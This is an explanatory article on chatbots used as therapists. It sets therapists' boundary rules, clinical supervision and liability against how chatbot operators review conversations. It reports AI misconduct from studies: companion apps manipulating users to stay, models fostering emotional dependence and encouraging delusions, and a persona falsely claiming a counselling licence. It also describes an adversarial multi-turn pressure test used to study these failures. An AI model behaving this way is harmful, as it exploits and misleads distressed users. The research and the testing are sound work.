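# Supervision, licensing and liability when chatbots act as therapists

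## Therapists' boundary rules and chatbots used for therapy

In the United States, psychologists, counsellors, clinical social workers, psychiatrists and other psychotherapists work under professional rules that cover their relationship with the client as well as the treatment. The rules that limit the relationship, called boundary norms, bar a therapist from having sex with a client, exploiting a client's trust, or continuing treatment that no longer helps. A therapist who breaks them may have to answer to a supervisor, a state licensing board or a court.

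Chatbots built on large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, now have similar conversations with millions of people about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. An operator, meaning the company that offers a chatbot to the public and can change how it behaves, has no licence to practise therapy and no clinical supervisor. American legislators, regulators and courts are still working out what, if anything, should replace licensing and supervision for chatbots.

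### What the codes forbid

The best-known statement of the boundary norms is the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). The norms are in its numbered standards, which the profession can enforce, rather than in its general principles, which are aspirational.

Standard 3.05 covers multiple relationships, also called dual relationships. A psychologist enters one by taking on a second role with a client (friend, employer, business partner), by forming a relationship with someone close to the client, or by promising to do either later. The code prohibits these relationships only if they could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or to risk exploiting or harming the client. For example, a therapist in a small town can buy bread from a client who runs the bakery, but hiring that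 client as a bookkeeper would be much harder to defend. Standard 3.08 forbids psychologists to exploit anyone over whom they have authority, including clients.

The code's rules on sex leave less to judgement. Psychologists may not have sexual relations with current clients or those clients' close relatives, and they may not take on former sexual partners as clients. They must wait at least two years after therapy ends before having sexual relations with a former client, and even then they must show that the relationship is not exploitative. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics, which covers counsellors, a separate profession, sets the wait at five years. It also applies its ban on sexual and romantic relationships to electronic contact and bars counsellors from having personal virtual relationships with current clients, for instance over social media.

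The rule on ending therapy gets less public attention, but it matters more for chatbots. Under standard 10.10, a psychologist must end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. The counselling code has nearly the same wording. Both also expect the therapist to prepare the client for the ending and to suggest other help if the client still needs it.

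These rules exist because of how therapy works. The client discloses a great deal and the therapist very little. Many clients arrive in distress, few can judge the quality of their care, and nobody else is in the room. Attachment to the therapist is often part of the treatment, so a client's willingness to take the relationship further, or to keep coming, is weak evidence that doing so is good for them.

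Some of these rules do not fit software well, because a chatbot has no outside business and no sexual desire. But a companion chatbot, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship, can be friend, confidant, romantic partner and counsellor in a single conversation. A human therapist who combined those roles would break nearly every standard above. With a chatbot, the operator is the party that stands to gain from the client's attachment.

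### The engagement incentive

Therapists also have a financial conflict of interest. A psychologist who bills by the hour earns more from a client who never gets better than from one who leaves after ten sessions, but has a duty to end treatment that isn't helping. A chatbot's operator has a similar incentive and no such duty. If an app charges $15 a month, a user who feels better and cancels after four months brings in $60, while one who stays for two years brings in $360. The operator can't tell from revenue alone which user was better off.

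The commercial pressure to keep users talking depends on how a company makes money. Companies funded by advertising earn more when users spend more time, while those charging a flat subscription need users to renew. Because the operator pays for the computing power behind every reply, a subscription business may even prefer customers who say little. For the makers of general assistants, emotional conversations are a small part of the traffic. All these companies are reluctant to turn users away. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) notes that using a language model as a therapist arguably violates the developer's own usage policy, and that companies rarely enforce such policies because they could lose users.

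*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. About four in ten responses were manipulative, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. One of the six apps, a wellness product, used none of these tactics. The team then reproduced the manipulative messages in controlled chats with about 3,300 American adults. They increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. Keeping users this way is close to the opposite of what standard 10.10 requires. It may also be bad business in the long run, because people who received the more coercive messages were more inclined to quit the app.

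### Four requirements of enforcement

Three institutions uphold the boundary norms for human therapists. In clinical supervision, a more senior clinician regularly reviews a therapist's cases and can direct the work. A state licensing board admits people to the profession, investigates complaints and can suspend or revoke a licence. Malpractice law lets an injured client sue over treatment that fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the same situation.

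They work in very different ways, and so do the substitutes that companies and legislators have proposed for chatbots. The four requirements below form a common test for comparing them. No statute or ethics code contains this test.

1. Someone outside the conversation sees it. The client may not recognise a violation, and the therapist has reasons not to report one.
2. A stated standard applies. A reviewer who can only say that an exchange felt wrong has nothing to hold anyone to.
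3. The judge is independent of revenue. Whoever decides whether the conduct was acceptable should not lose income by deciding that it was not.
4. The consequence reaches whoever can change the conduct. With a human therapist that is usually the therapist. With a chatbot it is the operator, since punishing a persona or deleting one account leaves the underlying model as it was.

An oversight mechanism can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A company's safety staff may check conversations against a written policy while their salaries depend on the product's growth. A court doesn't depend on that revenue, but it reviews a conversation only after someone is hurt and sues.

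Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, point out that human practitioners face professional liability for mistreatment, while chatbots acting as counsellors currently do not. They add that existing liability models and professional regulation do not obviously cover these chatbots. Their example is a persona named "Therapist" on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. The persona claimed to be a licensed clinical professional counsellor, and a small disclaimer below told users to treat everything it said as fiction. It had taken part in more than 40 million conversations.

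### Which chatbots, and how many people

People use three kinds of chatbot for emotional support. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika sell an ongoing relationship with a character. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are made for any task, and some people use them for emotional support. Purpose-built therapy apps, such as Woebot and the research system Therabot, aim to treat or manage a mental health problem, often with techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured method that works on a client's thoughts and habits. These categories easily overlap in use, as when a companion app hosts a "therapist" persona. Clinical intent does not guarantee safety either. Iftikhar and colleagues note that the National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot and suspended it five days later, after it had encouraged unhealthy eating.

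Several national surveys since the autumn of 2025 have tried to count chatbot users. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled adults about AI and health. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and teenagers for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) includes people from both age groups.

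| Survey | Respondents and date | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 adults, February–March 2026 | Information or advice about mental health, past year | 16% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
| RAND | 1,009 people aged 12–21, November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |

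Much of the difference between the estimates probably comes from how the questions were worded. KFF's 16% includes people who looked up the symptoms of anxiety, and only 9% of adults told KFF that they had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they might with a companion. RAND's question covers ordinary bad days, and its sample includes people up to 21, who use chatbots this way more than younger teenagers do. It is clearer that use is rising than how common it is. RAND's figure was 13.1% a year earlier, and the newer one represents about 8.2 million young people, roughly equal to the 19.8% in the same survey who had received counselling from a professional.

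General assistants reach far more people than companion apps. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer use Character.AI. Only 4% of adults say they turn to chatbots for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Purpose-built products may have a larger share of the mental health market than these surveys suggest. In a survey reported by TechTarget, 60% of people who used digital mental health tools used dedicated apps and 46% used general-purpose chatbots, though a dedicated app may not include a chatbot. Rules written only for companion apps, or only for products that call themselves therapy, would therefore miss many mental health conversations with chatbots.

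RAND also asked young users whether they had told anyone, and 63% had not, so for most of them no parent, doctor or counsellor knows that the conversations exist. Some adults do mention their chatbots to a therapist. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists. More than three-quarters had patients who discussed AI in therapy, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional. Of the psychologists surveyed, 36% said that patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. These figures can't give a rate of harm among users, because they are therapists' impressions of people already in treatment and come from the 6.3% who completed the survey. They do show that clinicians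 already see dependency, which is one of the things boundary norms exist to prevent.

### The case for chatbot support

Only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, partly because of cost, stigma and a shortage of services, according to research that Moore and colleagues cite. People without a therapist also lack the protection that supervisors and licensing boards provide, and their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a waiting list or no care at all.

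KFF's poll gives this argument some support. Thirty percent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health information or advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among everyone who had consulted AI about physical or mental health, 19% gave the cost of a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 29% cited cost and 38% cited lack of a provider or appointment. More users overall (65%) cited wanting a quick answer, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up in private. Chatbots cost little or nothing and are available at night, when even people with good insurance may have nobody to call.

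Most users say that chatbot therapy helps. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots found it somewhat or very helpful, although the researchers warn that the figure may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. Moore and colleagues oppose using language models as therapists but review other favourable evidence. In one survey of more than a thousand Replika users, some credited the app with keeping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. In a four-week randomised trial, people who used Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list.

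The Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model screened for signs of crisis, and clinicians read every message the chatbot sent so they could correct bad medical advice. This is closer supervision than most human therapists get. The trial is good evidence for a chatbot under clinical supervision, but it provides little evidence about an unsupervised one that anyone can use.

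Some people use chatbots in addition to professional care. RAND found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use chatbots for advice. In KFF's poll, 42% of adults who used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional, though the poll does not show how many of the rest needed to. Psychologists have mixed views. In the association's survey, 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, 93% had concerns about certain patients, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots would help when no professional is available. The wider public is more pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help.

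### What happens when researchers test them

Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University followed seven trained peer counsellors from May 2023 to October 2024. The counsellors wrote instructions telling various models to act as CBT practitioners, played the client in 110 sessions with them, and met weekly to compare notes. The researchers also took 27 publicly available sessions between real clients and human peer counsellors and had a model supply the counsellor's replies. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the sessions with the model's replies for ethical violations.

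The study lists 15 kinds of violation. Several are failures of skill, such as replies so long that one psychologist compared a session to a lecture. Others breach central boundary norms. The models used phrases like "I see you" and "dear friend" with people in grief, which the clinicians considered deceptive and likely to foster emotional dependence, with the chatbot becoming both friend and authority. When a client imagined that her father wished she had never been born, the model agreed with the feeling and deepened it, whereas a CBT therapist would have questioned it. In an exchange that the reviewing psychologist called abandonment, a client wrote of being lonely and too depressed, and the model answered that it was unable to help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person, without giving a crisis line.

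This is careful qualitative work that shows what kinds of things go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often, and it reviewed no human therapists in the same way. The client's words in the simulated sessions came from a conversation with someone else, so the client could not react to what the model said. The models tested, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, are now old.

Moore and colleagues identified 17 features of good care in ten guidelines and manuals that major American and British medical institutions use or recommend for training therapists. They tested models on some of these features in two experiments. The first adapted an established survey about stigma, which describes people with mental health conditions and asks how the respondent regards them. The second checked how models respond to signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and mania. To give the models the best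 chance of responding well, the team included its own summary of good practice in their instructions. The models, including GPT-4o, still expressed stigma and responded inappropriately to some critical situations, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking. Larger and newer models had these problems too. The paper limits its conclusions to systems much like those of April 2025. Its introduction mentions the death of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who had used Character.AI.

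The most detailed evidence on how much of this still holds in later models comes from *When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology. The team took 106 ethical principles from Chinese mental health law and professional codes and wrote 1,058 scenarios in which a user asks for something that one of the principles rules out. A second model plays the user and keeps up the pressure for as many as 15 turns, using ten tactics that include claims of urgency, appeals to authority, and telling the chatbot that it is the only one the user can trust. Before each turn, the program tries out tactics in side copies of the conversation and favours the ones that bring the chatbot closest to a violation. An automated judge decides whether a reply violates the principle. On a sample of 100 conversations, it agreed with human experts 87% of the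 time.

GPT-5.5, which did best of the nine models, broke a principle in its first reply in 7.5% of the scenarios and at some point in the conversation in 31%. The older GPT-4.1 did worse, at 13% and 52%. In both models, most failures came after an acceptable first reply, so a test that looks only at first replies would miss most of them. In the paper's opening example, a chatbot first helps a user think about a troubled relationship without deciding for them, but after enough pushing it tells the user to end the relationship.

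ChatCounselor and SoulChat, two open models tuned specifically for mental health support, failed in 94% and 78% of scenarios respectively. Both are small research models, so the results may not generalise well to commercial therapy apps, but they are a reason not to assume that a model performs well because it is labelled as a counselling model.

These percentages don't measure how often violations occur in ordinary use, because the program searches for weak points. Against one of the open models, randomly chosen tactics produced violations in 31% of scenarios, and the full search produced them in 56%. People in distress don't search systematically for weak points, but they do insist, plead and repeat the same request.

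Some chatbots can still encourage delusions. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that several major models could amplify delusions, paranoia and suicidal impulses, and that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most vulnerable, DigitalToday reported. The earlier stigma finding has had no comparable update because Wang and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so it is unclear whether the result still holds.

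The open models in the Harbin test broke rules on professional boundaries and multiple relationships less often than rules on most other subjects. They most often broke rules on consent, service arrangements and crisis management. The researchers suggest that models follow an explicit prohibition more easily than a duty that depends on context and procedure. One such duty is to end therapy that no longer helps, which requires a therapist to notice over months that a client has stopped improving. A 15-turn conversation is too short to show whether a chatbot would notice this, or whether its operator would want it to.

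## How clinical supervision works and what it achieves

Clinical supervision lets a second clinician notice what a therapist has missed, such as a client who stopped improving months ago. In the United States, it is mostly part of training. After a graduate degree, a future therapist spends about two years or more working under a licensed clinician and meeting that supervisor every week.

Section 4980.43.1 of the California Business and Professions Code, which applies to marriage and family therapists, defines supervision as "responsibility for, and control of," the quality of the trainee's services. A supervisor must keep cases within the trainee's competence, evaluate diagnoses and treatment decisions, and make sure the trainee follows the law. The supervisor must also address countertransference, the therapist's emotional reactions to a client. For example, a trainee who badly wants to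 be needed may find it hard to end a session on time.

### What the supervisor sees and can order

In an ordinary meeting, the trainee describes recent sessions and the supervisor asks questions. The supervisor can also read the trainee's notes, play back recordings, or watch a session as it happens, sometimes from behind a one-way screen. In one form of live supervision, the supervisor types advice onto a monitor that only the therapist can see. California largely lets the supervisor choose the methods but requires the client's written consent for observation and recording.

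Notes and spoken accounts contain only what the trainee noticed and chose to include. A recording shows the session itself, but recording is not always feasible and supervisors do not use it routinely (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025, *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision*). Supervisors therefore still rely on what the therapist chooses to tell them as a main source of information.

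Supervision time is also short. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Handbook for Future Licensed Clinical Social Workers*, a social worker needs 3,000 hours of supervised work over at least 104 weeks before applying for a licence. Each week must include an hour of supervision alone or with one other trainee, or two hours in a group, and more if the trainee counsels clients for over 10 hours. For marriage and family therapists, the California Business and Professions Code also requires an extra hour in any week with more than 10 client hours. Students still completing their degree need more, an average of one hour of supervision for every five hours with clients. A graduate who sees 20 clients in a week for an hour each must therefore have two hours of supervision, or six minutes per client.

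The trainee and supervisor have to choose which cases to discuss. Trainees tend to bring the ones that worry them, so a case that a trainee is wrongly confident about may never come up. A supervisor can look for such cases by going through the whole caseload or picking files at random. Supervisors can also use routine outcome monitoring, in which clients regularly fill in short questionnaires about how they are doing. This gives the supervisor evidence that does not come from the therapist. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* (Teti, Lo Coco and colleagues, 2026) maps the research on this method.

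Trials of using feedback on clients' progress in supervision have had mixed results. *Exploring the Relationship Between Clinical Supervision and Client Outcomes* (O'Leary, 2021) describes a trial with 28 trainees and 100 clients, in which clients did somewhat better when supervision included the clients' session-by-session ratings. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* (Kühne and colleagues, 2019) lists a trial with 138 patients that found no significant difference. In another trial, patients ended up more distressed when their therapists' supervisors received alerts about worsening than when the supervisors did not, although many patients and therapists dropped out.

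Because the law gives supervisors "control", a supervisor who finds a problem can tell the trainee to change the treatment, record the next session, refer the client to someone else or stop seeing the client. The trainee's hours also do not count towards a licence unless the supervisor signs the form that verifies them. Few other people in a therapist's career have as much power to correct a mistake while the client is still in treatment.

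### How supervisors answer for a trainee's work

Because the supervisor is responsible for the trainee's work, a licensing board can discipline both of them, and an injured client may be able to sue both. *A Tale of Two Supervisees* (Jensen, 2004) describes two California disciplinary cases against the same supervisor. In each, the board had to prove to an administrative law judge, by clear and convincing evidence, that the supervisor had been grossly negligent or reckless. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from what a reasonably competent supervisor would do.

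In the first case, a therapist whom Jensen calls Randy had a sexual relationship with a client and billed for therapy sessions that never happened. He also saw members of her family. His supervisor met him every week, but only listened to his reports. The supervisor never read the client's file, wasn't sure one existed, and never asked Randy to record a session. The judge found the supervisor grossly negligent, reasoning that supervisors need not assume trainees will break the law, but must expect them to make mistakes and should treat their reports with some scepticism. The judge thought a prudent supervisor would have recorded at least one session.

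The second therapist, "Rodney", had excellent references and relevant experience, and he impressed his colleagues in staff meetings. He lost control of his therapy with a client who had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves intense and unstable relationships. The therapy became highly sexualised and included physical embraces. His supervisor met him weekly, read his notes and discussed what to try next, but Rodney never disclosed that he and the client had taped their sessions. The judge cleared the supervisor, partly because nothing in the records would have revealed what was happening. The judge also thought that a delay of many years had weakened the board's case.

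Together, the two decisions require a supervisor to find what an attentive person could find. They gave Rodney's client no remedy against the supervisor for what Rodney had hidden. They also show that supervision is not always independent, because this supervisor had hired both therapists. A supervisor who owns the practice earns money from the sessions he or she is supposed to judge.

### Supervision after qualification

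California's requirement covers trainees, graduates working towards a licence, and applicants. Licensed therapists can practise without a supervisor and may never have to describe a case to anyone again. Many consult colleagues by choice, but this isn't supervision under California's definition because the colleague has no control over the work.

In the United Kingdom, professional bodies expect supervision to continue for as long as a therapist practises. O'Leary notes that it is not a legal requirement, though the British Psychological Society regards it as necessary for safe and effective practice. *How much supervision should I have?*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, sets a minimum of 1.5 hours a month for practising members. Members cannot average the hours over a year, and they can count only part of the time spent in group supervision. In a group of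 four or fewer, three hours of meetings count as 1.5. In Ireland, the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's *Accredited Member Supervision Requirements* calls for supervision at least once a month while a member is seeing clients.

BACP's *Guide to supervision* requires registered members to cooperate with audits of their compliance and allows staff to contact a member's supervisor to confirm that the supervision arrangement exists. These checks confirm that supervision takes place, but they are much weaker evidence that the supervisor would catch a violation.

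British supervision continues for more of a therapist's career than American supervision, but it is much less intensive. A counsellor who spends 20 hours a week with clients and receives only the BACP minimum gets about one minute of supervision per client hour, compared with six for the California graduate. Members are also responsible for arranging their own supervision. BACP lets qualified members supervise one another, an arrangement California would not count even for a trainee. The British system does give experienced therapists a regular occasion to admit that something is going wrong, which an American therapist 15 years into private practice may have to arrange independently.

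### A client who texts at all hours

Suppose a trainee is treating a recently divorced man for depression. After a difficult session she gives him her mobile number. Two months later he is sending her 30 messages a week, some at two in the morning, and she answers nearly all of them. He tells her she is the only person who understands him. No ethics code sets a maximum number of texts, and contact between sessions can be good care. But he has stopped calling his sister and friends, and his depression is no better.

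Supervision could reveal this in several ways. The trainee might mention that she is tired, and the supervisor might ask why. Her notes might refer to a conversation outside their sessions. On a recording, the client might say, "As I told you last night." His questionnaire scores might stay flat for eight weeks, which would be a reason to review the case in detail even if the trainee thought it was going well.

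The supervisor would probably tell her to raise the texting with the client at their next session, agree on hours when she will answer practical messages, and write an emergency plan that includes a crisis line and people he knows. This would be better than stopping her replies all at once, which a man who has come to depend on them could take as rejection. The supervisor would ask to hear a recording of the session and check the following week whether the texting had decreased. They would also talk about why she finds it so hard not to answer. If she couldn't keep to the plan, the supervisor could transfer the client to another therapist.

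Supervision could just as easily miss all this. The messages are on her own phone, and her notes cover only the sessions. She sees the texting as kindness, so she doesn't think to report it, or she suspects it is a mistake and doesn't want to look incompetent. She spends her six minutes on the case giving a thoughtful account of his divorce. A recording of a session might not help either if neither of them mentions the texts. A company that runs a chatbot can usually retrieve every message, whether or not it reviews them.

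### What therapists leave out

Trainee therapists often withhold information from their supervisors. Apostol and colleagues cite a study by Ladany and colleagues in which trainees recalled about eight times when they had withheld something, over an average of 15 supervision sessions. Some of this was harmless to clients, such as the negative feelings towards the supervisor that 97.2% had kept to themselves. But about 44% had withheld clinical mistakes, like forgetting to follow up a referral or failing to complete a full risk assessment. In a later study by Mehr and colleagues, 84.3% of supervisees had withheld something.

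Trainees hold things back because they worry about a poor evaluation, want to look competent, or think a matter is irrelevant. The supervisor who needs to hear about their mistakes also signs off their hours and, in some workplaces, is their manager. Apostol and colleagues combined eight qualitative studies with 180 participants and found that trainees judge how receptive a supervisor is before deciding what to share. They told collaborative supervisors more than rigid, authoritarian ones. This makes it hard to fix supervision simply by making it stricter, because a supervisor needs enough authority to correct trainees, but the more trainees fear that authority, the fewer mistakes they will disclose.

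### Whether clients do better

Researchers have studied supervision for decades, but they have mostly asked whether therapists like it and learn from it, and have done far less research on clients. O'Leary summarises a 2011 review by C. Edward Watkins that covered 30 years of work and found 18 studies supposedly about client outcomes, though several had not measured any. Watkins rated only one study as good and thought it was too early to draw conclusions about patients. His later survey of reviews was no more encouraging. O'Leary's own search found 12 eligible studies and little evidence that supervision contributes substantially to client welfare.

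Watkins rated only one study as good, a randomised trial in Australia by Bambling, King and colleagues (2006), *Clinical supervision*. As O'Leary describes it, 127 therapists treated 127 adults with major depression in eight sessions of problem-solving treatment, a short structured therapy. Some therapists had no supervision, and the others had eight supervision sessions focused on the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client. Clients of supervised therapists reported significantly less depression, and 6.2% of them left treatment early, compared with 30.6% of the other clients. Results did not differ significantly between supervision that taught specific skills and supervision that explored how the relationship was developing.

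The dropout result is striking, but the trial has serious weaknesses. It was small, everyone knew who had supervision, and therapists who believed in supervision may have worked harder when they got it. Kühne and colleagues list 103 patients in the three groups instead of 127, apparently because they counted only those who finished. If so, the depression scores compare only patients who stayed, and far more had left one side than the other. They also report differences between the groups after the first session, which is early for week-by-week correction to have had much effect.

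*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025), the newest meta-analysis, covers 32 studies and pools data from 13 of them. Across nine comparisons from seven trials, the average effect on patients' symptoms was 0.24 standard deviations in favour of supervision. An effect of that size would leave the average patient of a supervised therapist better off than about 59% of the comparison group. The confidence interval ran from zero to 0.48, so the result just missed statistical significance. Some of the trials compared one type of supervision with another, which could hide a benefit, but the effect was still only 0.28, and not significant, when the comparison group's therapists had no supervision.

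Therapists themselves seemed to gain more from supervision. Compared with no supervision, it improved their competence by 0.95 standard deviations and their alliance with patients by 1.12. Both effects were large and significant, but they were based on only three and four comparisons, respectively. Greater competence may not help patients much, however. Schreyer and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found almost no relationship between therapists' competence and patients' outcomes, and a smaller one that found a modest relationship. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes of supervision.

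Two of the trials also show how hard supervision is to study. One assigned patients, rather than therapists, to have their cases discussed, and those patients did no better than the others, possibly because the therapists applied what they learned to all their clients. In the other, supervision that included listening to recordings had almost no effect on symptoms compared with no supervision, and the researchers suspected that the listening had used up the time for discussion. Recordings may still be the best way to catch misconduct, even if listening to them is a poor use of time meant for improving treatment.

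Schreyer and colleagues report that a 2021 meta-analysis by Keum and Wang found a small, significant correlation between what happens in supervision and how therapy goes, with large differences between studies. The correlation doesn't establish cause, since a trainee whose clients are improving may also get on better with the supervisor. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's *Outcomes Framework for Supervision* cites a large 2016 study, later replicated, in which differences between supervisors explained less than 1% of the variation in client outcomes. This suggests that replacing an average supervisor with a better one would not change symptoms much. It doesn't show whether supervision itself helps, because all the therapists in such a comparison have a supervisor.

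Supervision can also be inadequate or harmful. In *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision*, Ellis and colleagues (2014) drew up criteria for minimally adequate supervision, had 34 experts rate descriptions of inadequate and harmful practice, and then surveyed 363 supervisees. By these definitions, 93.0% were receiving inadequate supervision at the time and 35.3% were receiving harmful supervision. More than half had received harmful supervision at some point. The 93.0% figure is so high that it probably reflects demanding criteria as much as widespread neglect. The survey also relied on supervisees' accounts and did not measure harm to clients. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a therapist with a signed form for 3,000 hours was closely supervised.

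None of this research shows how often supervision prevents sexual contact, exploitation or dependency. Schreyer and colleagues could pool results only for competence, alliance and symptoms. Supervision in their studies lasted 13 weeks on average, which is too short to observe many serious violations or to test the British practice of supervising therapists throughout their careers. The argument that supervision protects clients from such harm therefore rests mainly on how it works. That argument is most convincing for honest mistakes, like the trainee's texting, provided she mentions it or leaves some trace. Weekly meetings and careful reading of the notes offer very little protection against a therapist who conceals misconduct as well as Rodney did.

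## Internal review at chatbot companies compared with supervision

Internal review is a chatbot operator's own monitoring, testing and escalation of conversations by staff, contractors or software. It is the closest thing most chatbot companies have to clinical supervision. An operator has a written record of nearly every conversation and can search all of it by computer, whereas Rodney's supervisor never learned that tapes of the sessions existed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described its internal review in some detail.

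### How a conversation reaches a human reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users who may be planning violence. Software scans what people write and how they behave, partly with classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories). When it flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke OpenAI's rules, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI can then ban the user, and it notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

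When a user talks about suicide, ChatGPT shows local crisis lines and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone close to them. OpenAI also planned to move some conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model, which is slower and follows safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests.

Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them to possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI's head of youth and families said in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is alerted, and that the company aims to send the alert within an hour.

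Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team then reads the case, and OpenAI again aims to finish this review within an hour. If the team agrees that the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message to tell them that self-harm came up and ask them to check in. The message contains no transcript.

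OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is not an emergency service or a substitute for mental health care. The feature also can't help users who never set it up or have nobody to name, and the loneliest users are the most likely to have nobody.

Less is known about review at companion apps. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a limit that depends on knowing who is under 18. According to Infobae (2026), a group of states said in a court filing that more than 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts gave an age under 18. That count leaves out any teenager who lied about their age. Character.AI also gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and it included those scores in the assets it put up for sale after filing for bankruptcy in 2026, according to IBTimes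 UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. It is unclear what the company did when a user scored high.

### What OpenAI's clinicians did

OpenAI has used clinicians mostly to help change the model, which affects everyone who uses it, rather than to review individual accounts. The company reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped it over several months. They wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, analysed and rated the replies of different models, and gave general advice. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and had outside experts review its definitions. It then trained the model to follow the guides and tested it on conversations chosen because models tend to handle them badly. The new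 version went live on October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

The results cover three kinds of conversation. The live-traffic column compares the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Cut in substandard replies, live traffic | Cut in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
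|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

OpenAI's initial estimate is that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. Conversations with these signs are so rare that a small change in how the company counts them can change the estimate considerably.

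News reports and OpenAI itself often summarise the programme as a 65% to 80% cut in bad replies. The figure refers to replies that did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guides and does not measure harm to users. OpenAI gave no starting rate for live traffic, so a 65% cut could mean that failures fell from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The first would leave ten times as many bad replies as the second.

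The clinicians' ratings are probably better evidence than the automated tests, because people with clinical training read the replies. The clinicians still found a substantial improvement, but a smaller one. On emotional attachment, for example, the automated failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a cut of 94%, while clinicians saw a cut of 42%. The two comparisons used different older models, so the figures needn't match. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Human supervisors would disagree about some replies too, but this disagreement means that the written standard leaves a lot to judgement.

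OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. In the published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A therapist might well ask the same question, but in a session that ends at a set time. When a chatbot asks it, the question also invites the user to continue the conversation.

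OpenAI has since worked on longer conversations. In 2025 it reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations, and it later described tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The Harbin researchers' result for GPT-5.5 suggests that a newer model can still become less reliable when users persist, though their test covered a much wider set of professional duties. OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others, so they would not detect that a user has stopped getting better.

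### Missing alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

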